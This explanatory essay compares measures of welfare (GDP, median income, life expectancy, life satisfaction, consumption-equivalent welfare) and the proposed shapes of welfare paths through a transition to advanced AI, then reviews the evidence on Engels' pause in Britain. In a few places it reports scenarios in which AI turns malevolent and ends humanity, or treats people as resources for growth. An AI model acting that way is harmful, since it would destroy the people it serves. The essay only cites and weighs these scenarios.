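# Possible paths of human welfare through the transition to advanced AI

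## What is a welfare trajectory, and what is being measured?

A welfare trajectory is the course over time of how well people's lives go, plotted on a stated measure such as income, length of life or reported happiness. In a transition to transformative AI, as work passes from people to machines, the trajectory might rise steadily or ever faster, dip and recover, level off, decline, or end suddenly in extinction. Transformative AI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, uses a looser one, an economy in which AI can perform, coordinate or improve a large share of valuable cognitive work.

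Accurate measurements of the same future can show welfare rising, staying flat or falling, depending on which measure is used. Suppose a country has ten people. One has an income of $20,000 a year, eight have $50,000, and one, who owns most of the capital, has $180,000. Twenty years later, AI does much of the work. The owner now has $785,000, the eight still have $50,000, and the poorest has $15,000. Average income has doubled from $60,000 to $120,000, but the median, the income of the person in the middle of the ranking, has stayed at $50,000. The lowest income has fallen by a quarter.

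### What can go on the vertical axis

GDP per capita, a country's yearly output divided by its population, is the usual stand-in for living standards. Wynne and Derr (2025) use it that way in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* and put its US growth at about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars and the Great Depression. That compounds to roughly an eighteenfold rise. But GDP excludes free time, length of life and the state of the natural environment, and a per-person average doesn't show how output is distributed. GDP also depends on prices, which could be a growing problem because, as Ruan points out, the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero while its benefit is immense. For example, free and excellent medical advice from an AI system would add little to GDP even if it saved many lives.

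Median income avoids the problem the doctor complained about, but it tracks only the middle person's income. In the ten-person country, it would not change if the poorest lost everything. Like GDP, it also leaves out health and leisure.

Life expectancy at birth is the number of years a newborn would live, on average, if this year's death rates at every age stayed the same. It therefore measures current mortality and does not forecast changes in it. If AI produced a cure for most cancers in 2045, life expectancy for 2035 would not reflect it, although many people alive in 2035 would benefit. It also does not distinguish healthy years from sick ones.

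The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index combines health, schooling and income after converting each to a scale from zero to one. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set the top of those scales at a life expectancy of 85 years, 18 expected and 15 completed years of schooling, and an income of $75,000 per person. Those ceilings make the index a poor measure of welfare through the transition to advanced AI, because a country already at $75,000 per person could grow ten times richer without raising its income score.

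Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people directly. The Gallup World Poll asks respondents to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) averages three years of answers, about 1,000 a year in most countries. Finland ranks first at 7.76, the United States scores 6.82, and Afghanistan ranks last at 1.45. This measure lets respondents, rather than statisticians, decide what matters in a life. Its drawback is that the scale stops at 10, a limit that comes up repeatedly in the dispute over income and happiness.

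Consumption-equivalent welfare tries to put several of these things on one scale with a clear unit. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine someone choosing between a whole life as a random resident of France and one as a random resident of the United States with all consumption multiplied by a factor λ. The person doesn't know whether either life will be rich or poor, long or short, hard-working or leisurely. French welfare relative to American is the value of λ at which the person has no preference. In 2005, French GDP per capita was 67 percent of the US level, and French consumption was only 60 percent. But the French lived to about 80 rather than 77, worked 535 hours per person a year rather than 877, and shared consumption more equally. Including these differences raises French welfare to 92 percent of the US level.

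In the simplest version of the method, the comparison breaks into four parts:

log λ = [(e_F − e_US) / e_US] · u_F + log(c_F / c_US) + [v(ℓ_F) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ_F² − σ_US²)

Here e is life expectancy, u_F the expected utility of a year lived in France, c average consumption, v(ℓ) the utility of leisure, and σ² the variance of log consumption across people, a measure of inequality. If consumption follows the lognormal distribution, a common approximation for incomes, subtracting ½σ² from the logarithm of the minister's average gives the logarithm of the doctor's median. So under this assumption, this version of the measure tracks median rather than average consumption. It still gives every person equal weight, and Jones and Klenow reject the philosopher John Rawls's "maximin" rule, which puts all the weight on the worst-off.

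Across the 13 countries with detailed household data, the welfare measure and GDP per capita have a correlation of 0.98, but the median gap between them is about 35 percent. The correlation is high despite this gap because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64. Within one country, income may only double or triple over a few decades, so a gap of a third could change a rise into a plateau. Welfare on this measure also grew faster than income from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, averaging 3.1 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent, mostly because people were living longer.

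In this measure, Malawi's life expectancy of 50 lowers its welfare by a smaller proportion than South Africa's life expectancy of 61 lowers South Africa's, because the formula assigns less utility to each lost year in the poorer country. Jones and Klenow call the effect of this weighting in very poor countries extreme, and find much larger welfare differences when they value the lost years at the US level instead. The measure also omits non-fatal illness, public safety, political freedom and the environment. Its most serious limitation for a period of rapid change is one that Jones and Klenow (2016) acknowledge in the appendix for *Beyond GDP?*, where they write that it is "not good at capturing transition dynamics". It assumes that a person born in a given year will face that year's death rates and working hours for life, with consumption growing at one common rate. Jones and Klenow give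 China after 1978 as a case where actual lifetimes could differ markedly from this snapshot, and an AI transition would be another.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, all three start at an income of 100.

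| Year | Linear (adds 50 per decade) | Exponential (adds 50% per decade) | Faster than exponential (adds 50%, then 100%, 150%, 200%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 20 | 200 | 225 | 300 |
| 30 | 250 | 338 | 750 |
| 40 | 300 | 506 | 2,250 |

The columns are identical at year 10, so nobody could tell from income alone which path the country was on. By year 40, income on the fastest path is more than seven times income on the slowest. Small differences in a constant growth rate also add up. Jones and Klenow note that growth of 2 percent a year multiplies living standards by about 7 over a century, while growth of 3 percent multiplies them by about 20.

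In the extreme case of faster-than-exponential growth, the curve goes to infinity in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, the doubling times sum to 40 years, so this happens at year 40. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) includes a singularity among the possibilities if machines come to produce new ideas themselves.

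The apparent shape also depends on the scale of the axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies income by the same factor, the exponential column becomes a straight line, the linear column gradually flattens, and only the last column still curves upward. The shape changes more if we plot the good that income does instead of income itself.

### What extra consumption is worth

Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare than the one before. A thousand dollars matters more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $200,000. To say how much more, economists usually write the utility of a year of life as

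u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

where c is consumption, measured so that today's US average equals 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The risk aversion coefficient γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. The constant ū fixes how good it is to be alive at all, on a scale where death counts as zero. Without it, every value of γ above 1 would make utility negative and life worse than death.

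Jones sets ū using the amounts Americans pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. These amounts imply that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 per year. Average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In the model, that ratio is u(c) / (u′(c) · c), where dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts utility into consumption. At today's consumption, c = 1, the ratio equals u(1) because u′(1) = 1 for any γ. Today's yearly utility is therefore 6 whatever the value of γ, and ū is set to the level that gives this result.

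| γ | ū | Utility today | Consumption doubled | Consumption × 10 | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A tenfold rise in consumption is comparable to more than a century of past American growth. With γ = 1, it raises yearly utility by well over a third. With γ = 2, it raises yearly utility by 15 percent, and even infinite consumption would add hardly any more, since utility can never exceed 7. Economists call utility with such a limit bounded utility, and Jones's conclusions about extinction risk depend heavily on it. Bounded utility also makes longer life more valuable relative to higher consumption. At γ = 2, if later years count as much as earlier ones, living a sixth longer at today's consumption is worth as much as infinite consumption over the present lifespan.

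The starting figure of $10 million is debatable. Jones and Klenow use $6 million, in 2007 prices, which is near the low end of a range from earlier surveys. A lower figure gives extra consumption more weight relative to extra years, but the ceiling remains for any γ above 1.

Applying this function to the growth table changes the shape of the curves. With γ = 1, exponential growth in consumption becomes linear growth in utility, at about 0.4 per decade. With γ = 2, utility levels off even in the faster-than-exponential column, rising by 0.33 in each of the first two decades, 0.20 in the third and 0.09 in the fourth.

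In the ten-person country, whether the welfare curve rises or falls depends on γ. If we treat income as consumption and count each person's utility equally, then with γ = 1 the twenty years of AI are equivalent to a 13 percent rise in everybody's income, far less than the minister's doubling. With γ = 2, they are equivalent to a cut of about 5 percent in everybody's income, because the $5,000 that the poorest person lost outweighs the owner's extra $605,000.

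### Does life satisfaction keep rising with income?

Satisfaction surveys can help check how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. The dispute over these surveys goes back to 1974, when the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer without reporting greater satisfaction. Yet at any one time, richer people and richer countries report greater satisfaction than poorer ones, a contrast known as the Easterlin paradox.

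Recent European data are evidence against a strong form of it. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used four rounds of a survey in 33 countries between 2006 and 2023, with almost 178,000 respondents. Countries with twice the GDP per capita scored about 0.9 points higher on life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, and 0.6 points higher on emotional well-being, a score of how often people had felt happy or sad in the past week. Changes within countries over time gave similar figures. However, the correlations were near or below zero in Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, and the design cannot establish that income was the cause.

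Helliwell and colleagues report that life evaluations fell significantly in fifteen Western industrial countries and rose significantly in four between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. In their statistical model, which also includes healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption, a doubling of GDP per capita is associated with life evaluations only about 0.2 points higher. Much of the apparent effect of income may therefore work through health and social life, or be caused by them.

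Flat ladder scores are also hard to interpret. People may get used to better conditions and end up no more satisfied, which is known as the "hedonic treadmill". Or they may be more satisfied but grade more strictly, because the best possible life they can imagine has improved too, which is known as rescaling. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) explore rescaling by comparing how people remember their past satisfaction with what respondents reported at the time. Their corrected US series, from 1959 to 2008, rises roughly in step with GDP. Average reported satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, which is a reason to take rescaling seriously. But the correction assumes that rescaling occurs, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has yet definitively separated it from the treadmill. If AI made life much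 better and ladder scores stayed flat, it would again be unclear whether people had become more satisfied.

Research on individuals increasingly suggests that happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness levelled off at an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau in more than a million phone reports made during the day. The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and concluded that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20 percent. Even that is doubtful, because *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) showed that they had assumed the $100,000 threshold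 rather than estimated it, and found only weak evidence for any flattening when the curve's shape was not fixed in advance. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) found that two samples of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, were substantially happier than people with more ordinary high incomes.

Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, go further and argue that the joint reanalysis gives no support to diminishing marginal utility of income. That is difficult to accept for the population as a whole. Average happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, so an extra $1,000 goes with about a tenth as much additional happiness at $200,000 as at $20,000.

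If each step on the happiness scale represents the same amount of utility, γ = 1 predicts a straight line of that sort. Prati and Senik cite experiments in which respondents treat the steps as roughly equal. If steps near the top represent less utility than steps near the bottom, the same answers would fit a higher γ and a ceiling on utility. The rich people in these surveys also live in a world where most others are not rich, and no country has yet had an average income ten times that of the United States.

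## What shapes have been proposed?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have drawn the future course of welfare, or of some stand-in for it, in about eight shapes.

| Shape | What happens to welfare |
|---|---|
| Steady rise | It keeps growing at roughly its historical rate |
| One-off lift | It grows faster for some years, then returns to the old rate from a higher level |
| Acceleration | The growth rate itself goes up, perhaps without limit |
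| Dip then rise | It falls for years or decades before passing its starting level |
| Plateau | It levels off and stays there |
| Slow decline | It falls gradually, with no single disaster |
| Collapse | It drops sharply, and the survivors either rebuild or don't |
| Sudden end | Everyone dies |

Most of the published drawings plot GDP per capita or technological capability rather than welfare itself.

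### The Dallas Fed chart

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart by Wynne and Derr that shows US GDP per capita since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050. One path continues the trend of 1.9 percent growth a year, which would make the average American about 63 percent richer in 2050 than in 2024. This path represents the view that AI is the latest in a series of technologies, like electricity and the computer, that kept living standards rising at their usual rate.

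A second line adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade. Wynne and Derr consider this more reasonable than the extremes, and they take the figure from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs from 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. If growth returns to trend after the decade, income ends up about 3 percent above the old path, or about a year and a half of ordinary growth. Wynne and Derr put the difference in 2050 at a few thousand dollars per person. The Goldman Sachs median would raise income by about 16 percent and the top of the range by about a third, but even then growth after the decade would be no faster than before.

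The other two lines are hypothetical. In the benign singularity, machines improve at an increasing rate until they can produce everything, and the line shoots upward. In the extinction version, machines overtake human intelligence, turn malevolent and end the human species, and the line falls to zero. Wynne and Derr write that little empirical evidence supports putting much weight on either. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the two lines aren't based on any model, regression or spreadsheet, and compares them to fan fiction. That is a fair description of how they came about, though Wynne and Derr do label them as hypothetical. But machines could not do all human work at any point in the 150 years of data, so the data could hardly have contained evidence for either extreme, and the lack of such evidence is only weak evidence against them.

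### Five paths from five studies

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot world GDP per capita, taking each line from a published source. They fit a trend of 2.07 percent a year to the period from 1950 to 2024 and convert each source's claims into yearly growth rates.

O'Neill and colleagues base their "modest growth" path on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add a total of 0.93 to 1.56 percent to US GDP over ten years, depending on how much investment it attracts. They use the midpoint, or 0.12 points a year. "Widespread adoption" follows a 2023 Goldman Sachs report that estimated the gain at 7 percent over ten years. In "baseline AGI", which follows the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can)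 automates all work within 20 years. "Intelligence explosion" follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year by the end of the decade. The extinction path follows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

The last column of the table compounds these growth rates to 2050.

| Path | Yearly growth in world GDP per capita | Level in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
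|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 1.7 |
| Modest growth | 2.19% from 2026 | 1.7 |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 |
| Baseline AGI | Climbs from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045, then stays there | about 15 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2.07% in 2026, 15% in 2027, then 30% | about 490 |
| Human extinction | Same as Baseline AGI until 2030, then a drop to zero in 2031 | 0 |

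Some of the conversions are rough. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years in the United States, but O'Neill and colleagues apply it to the whole world with no end date, while they end the Goldman Sachs boost after 2035. If both lines continued, the "modest" one would overtake the "widespread" one in the early 2080s. Aschenbrenner also mentioned the possibility of several doublings a year, which the drawn path omits. The extinction path is growing at about 5 percent just before it ends, close to what Yudkowsky has said he expects, but O'Neill and colleagues chose the year 2031 themselves.

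These problems are small next to the gap between 1.8 and 490. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what each study assumes about the technology. The low estimates are based on AI about as capable as GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer systems have far surpassed, and the high ones on the arrival of AGI. An economist could therefore accept both Acemoglu's number for the AI of 2023 and Korinek and Suh's for AGI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a similar spread among forecasts for the next decade, from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

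Korinek and Suh's scenario also includes a collapse in wages before automation is complete, while output keeps climbing.

O'Neill and colleagues argue more broadly that an economy organised around growth makes AI more dangerous. Companies competing for profit and market share have a reason to put speed ahead of safety, and their owners would collect much of the gain from replacing workers. More efficient technology might not protect the environment, because producers tend to respond to lower costs by making and selling more (the rebound effect). An AI trained to pursue endless growth might also treat people as resources for that growth. O'Neill and colleagues want a "post-growth" economy that aims at enough for everyone within environmental limits, with policies including caps on resource use and not-for-profit ownership of AI companies.

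The point about competition is persuasive, although governments racing for military advantage would face the same pressure even if they did not care about GDP. The point about training is much weaker. Developers do not train models on a country's growth target, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how that target would become a training objective. Their chart also has no line for the post-growth economy they recommend, so it cannot show whether people would be better off in one.

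### Dips that are real and dips that are not

Neither chart includes a path that falls and then recovers. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a reason to expect one in the productivity statistics. Technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as computers and AI, need a lot of supporting investment before they pay off. Firms have to retrain staff, redesign how they work and build new software around the technology. National accounts measure much of this investment poorly or not at all.

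One proposed shape is a J, in which measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to reorganising the business around AI, and the other 90 make 90 units. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity, even if the reorganisation is worth the 10 missing units, because they count all 100 workers but not the value of the reorganisation. A few years later the same 100 workers make 120 units. Statisticians now overstate productivity growth, because they credit the whole increase to efficiency when part of it is the return on an investment they never counted.

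Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the error for computer hardware and software in the United States. When they count the related intangible investment, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) is 15.9 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

This kind of dip is not in itself a fall in welfare, because the missing output exists but isn't counted in the accounts. People may have less to consume during the reorganisation, as they would if the firm were building a factory, but they are giving up consumption now for more of it later. But a worker who loses a job to AI and never finds another as good suffers a real loss, even if output eventually rises. During Engels' pause, a long period in Britain's early industrialisation, wages stagnated while output grew. Productivity figures alone don't show whether a dip reflects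 mismeasurement or harm.

They also can't show in advance that the later rise in the J-curve will happen. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that US total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.11 percent a year between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, slightly below the historical average of 1.23 percent. Those figures are equally consistent with the start of a J-curve and with AI having had little effect on productivity over that period.

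A slow decline could be even harder to see, especially if output were rising. O'Neill and colleagues offer some evidence of how one might happen. Across 417 occupations, workers found less satisfaction and meaning in the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013. That pattern disappears, and even reverses slightly, with 2023 estimates of exposure to language models. AI may therefore take over work that people value, and GDP would not record the loss. But the satisfaction survey dates from 2013 to 2015, and the reversed relationship explains only about 1 percent of the variation between jobs. Exposure also means only that AI could save time on a job's tasks, not that the job would disappear.

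### Collapse, plateau and the longer run

Philosophers and risk researchers sorted such paths into types well before the current charts. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) distinguishes four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", a radical change in the human condition that might come gradually or in an abrupt singularity. He plots the level of technological development on the vertical axis, and warns against assuming that more technology makes life better.

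Bostrom thinks that staying near the present level is implausible, because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. He also finds the possible reasons for technology to level off at a somewhat higher level weak. The laws of physics seem to allow far more advanced technology. Extreme complexity might block some inventions, but to cause a plateau it would have to block every route to a posthuman condition. A decision to stop development would have to bind every country permanently. He allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could maintain a plateau for a long time.

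He argues that endlessly repeated collapse is improbable. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and the pattern could end in any cycle. If it had a 10 percent chance of ending in each cycle, the probability of it lasting 50 cycles would be about half a percent.

These are arguments about technology. With bounded utility, welfare could reach a plateau even if technology did not.

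Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, propose four classes: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They leave the vertical axis unlabelled to allow for different measures of a civilisation's size, and say that their curves are not meant to be precise. Like Bostrom, they doubt that the status quo can last.

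Baum and colleagues are less confident than Bostrom that humanity would recover from a collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a disaster that people would survive but could never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues think survivors who lost agriculture would probably redevelop it, but that a society with agriculture and no industry might be about as likely to stay that way as to industrialise again. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, possibly because of an unusual combination of circumstances, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But survivors would also have advantages that eighteenth-century Britain lacked, including refined metal in the ruins and proof that industry is possible. Neither view deserves much confidence, because there is only one historical case to learn from.

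*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated cycles of collapse and recovery in ten possible futures, each lasting 1,000 years. Its main measure is the "duty cycle", the fraction of a civilisation's lifespan in which it is technologically active. A civilisation active for 600 years out of 1,000 would score 0.6, however well or badly people lived in those years.

Baum and colleagues also include the possibility that welfare falls below zero, which a GDP chart cannot show. This could happen, for instance, if a small group used powerful technology to enslave everyone else and made most lives worse than no life at all. They also note that automated machines might keep producing after human extinction, so total output could stay above zero after human welfare had ended.

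### What a drawn path can and cannot show

Anyone who draws a path has to choose a measure, a starting date and a growth rate, which other people can then check. O'Neill and colleagues wrote down a rate for every year, so their odd treatment of Acemoglu's estimate is easy to find. A vague prediction that AI will "transform the economy" is much harder to check.

A line on a chart doesn't show how likely a path is or what would cause it. Wynne and Derr drew four lines and consider two of them poorly supported, but a reader couldn't tell that from their shapes. Income might stay flat because AI stopped improving, because regulators restricted it, or because its owners kept all the gains, and each cause would call for a different response.

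A formal model can explain why a path takes the shape it does, at least within its own assumptions. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, derive three paths to 2030 from a model in which AI automates cognitive work and displaced workers have to look for other occupations. In the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. The pace of AI progress is an input to the model, so estimating how likely this path is requires a separate forecast of that pace.

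## Did welfare rise smoothly in earlier transitions?

Britain's Industrial Revolution, from about the 1760s to the 1830s, has the best records of any earlier transition, and economists often cite it as a warning about AI. Output per worker grew, but ordinary workers may have waited two generations for much of the benefit. Estimates of how long they waited, and for which benefits, depend on which prices, working hours and health records historians use.

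### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named a period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of England's industrial workers. Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. On his figures, real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

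Allen explains both the pause and the recovery with the same mechanism. The new technology let each worker produce more, but only with more capital. Some of this was machinery, and much was housing and infrastructure for the growing towns. Extra labour could do little to make up for missing capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily producers can replace one with the other, at about 0.2, where zero would mean fixed proportions. Capital was therefore scarce, and its annual return rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

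Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come out of profits and rents. Allen estimates the relationship as

I/Y = 0.196 φ_K + 0.138 φ_T

where I/Y is the fraction of national income invested, φ_K the share of income going to profits and φ_T the share going to land rents. Capitalists, in other words, saved about a fifth of their income and landowners about a seventh. Around 1780, Allen's shares are 23 percent for profits and 21 percent for rents, so the formula gives investment of 7.5 percent of national income. Around 1860 they are 47 and 8.5 percent, and investment comes to 10.4 percent. The extra investment gradually built up the capital that the technology required. After that, wages could rise in line with output.

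When Allen runs the model without population growth, the pause disappears, because the economy no longer has to house and equip so many new workers. But population growth cannot be the whole cause, since Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so the fact that it gets the timing of the turn right is evidence in its favor, though weak evidence if the historical figures are wrong.

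### How prices and working days change the result

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) argues that some of them are. Newer estimates show a smaller rise in output per worker, and the rise in wages varies greatly between series. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) uses the pay of building workers, while *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) uses the pay of people hired by the year. The table includes Crafts's figures for both series, though those for Clark's come from a later paper.

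| Measure | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer estimates | 38% |
| Real wages, Allen's headline figure | 12% |
| Real wages, with a cost-of-living index that Allen built | about 20% |
| Real yearly incomes, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark's later series | 47% |
| Wages relative to the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts | 44% |

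The fourth and last rows use the same money wages and differ only in the prices. If a cotton worker's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the wage buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. Judging workers' living standards requires the prices of what they buy, while calculating the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, requires the prices of what the country produces.

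On that calculation, Crafts finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 44 percent. The profit share also rose, at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. Part of the benefit of British productivity also went abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, British export prices fell by more than 40 percent relative to import prices, so foreign customers got much cheaper cloth.

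If Crafts's shares are right, they undermine Allen's mechanism. With them, the savings formula predicts that investment rose only from 6.4 percent of national income in 1770 to 7.3 percent in 1860. Re-estimating the formula with those shares might change it, but a squeeze on labour still could not explain the extra investment.

Neither Allen nor Crafts is persuaded by Clark's more optimistic figures. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined the best parts of Clark's price index with those of an older one by the historian Charles Feinstein, and got wage growth close to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's index produces a pause, though a milder one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data. The most defensible reading for 1780 to 1840 is that workers' purchasing power grew about half as fast as output per worker. That is still a real lag, but a much smaller one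 than if wages had grown 12 percent while output per worker grew 46 percent.

Estimates of yearly income also depend on the number of days people worked. Historians have usually converted daily wages into yearly incomes by assuming a 250-day working year in every century. If a labourer on an unchanged daily wage goes from 250 days to 300, yearly income rises by a fifth, but this method misses the increase. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to workers on yearly contracts and calculated how many days a day labourer would need to work to earn as much. That number rises from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. They had to assume a value for the board and lodging that many of these workers received, and that the two kinds of worker earned similar amounts over a year. But court records of how people spent their time also point to very long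 working years.

Their series makes the gap between incomes and output much smaller. But workers may not have been much better off, because, as Humphries and Weisdorf acknowledge, the gains probably came from working more each year. A measure that counts leisure, like Jones and Klenow's, would show a smaller improvement than the 35 percent in the table.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, goes further than any of these historians. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) calls the story of the pause contested at best and possibly wrong. It cites research finding large material gains after 1820 and a stable labour share from 1820 to 1870, but neither covers the first two decades of the century. It also blames bad harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars, which might explain why wages stagnated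 but do not show that they rose. Finally, it treats the phrase "Engels' pause" as suspect because it came from Engels, but Allen coined it.

ITIF's claim that there was little new output to share is better supported. Labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Crafts estimates that steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Meanwhile the population was growing more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. If the earlier relationship between population and pay had held, the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead wages rose by 12 percent from their 1770 level. A nearly flat path can therefore be a large improvement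 on what would otherwise have happened.

### The handloom weavers

Regardless of the dispute over averages, the people who wove cotton cloth by hand first gained from mechanisation and then lost. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers to turn it into cloth. Weavers' money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom mechanised weaving too. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 of them were left.

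MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) compares handloom weavers with workers in cotton factories. The weavers earned about twice as much as the factory workers in 1806 but 25 percent less by 1820. Their real wages fell to about a quarter of the peak and then kept falling. The trade did not start to shrink until the 1830s, so overcrowding probably pushed wages down along with competition from the machines.

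Weavers stayed in a failing trade for several reasons. Many had worked at home and set their own hours, and they disliked the discipline and danger of the factories. For at least the first two decades of the nineteenth century, there were also too few factory jobs. Spinning was already mechanised, repairing looms employed few people, and Lancashire had no other booming industry.

The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what was happening in textiles. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, conclude that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make labour more productive, or with enough hiring in related industries. Both eventually appeared in Britain. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent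 in 1846. But there is no evidence that the new clerks and shopkeepers were former weavers, and a weaver who lost three-quarters of a good income would have gained little if the new jobs went to other people.

### Health during industrialisation

Health and wages did not improve at the same time. Life expectancy in England rose from the mid-thirties in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, through the worst of the pause, and then hardly improved until the 1870s. It fell in the large provincial cities, and *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney, 1998) estimates a drop from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. This is usually blamed on crowded housing, sewage and contaminated water. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Romola Davenport, 2020) agrees that more young children died from the 1830s, but finds the same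 rise well outside the industrial towns. Davenport suggests that a deadlier form of scarlet fever was partly responsible, in which case some of the fall in life expectancy had little to do with factories.

Adult height is another clue, because hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth. *Height, Health and History* (Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, 1990) found that British military recruits born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. But *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz, 2017) points out that Britain's army relied on volunteers, so these samples may mislead. If civilian jobs improved and tall, healthy men stopped enlisting, recruits would get shorter even if the population did not.

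The evidence on mortality is stronger than the evidence on height, and it suggests a longer dip. Someone in Manchester in the 1830s might at last have been earning more, but life expectancy in the city was below 30.

### The adoption of farming

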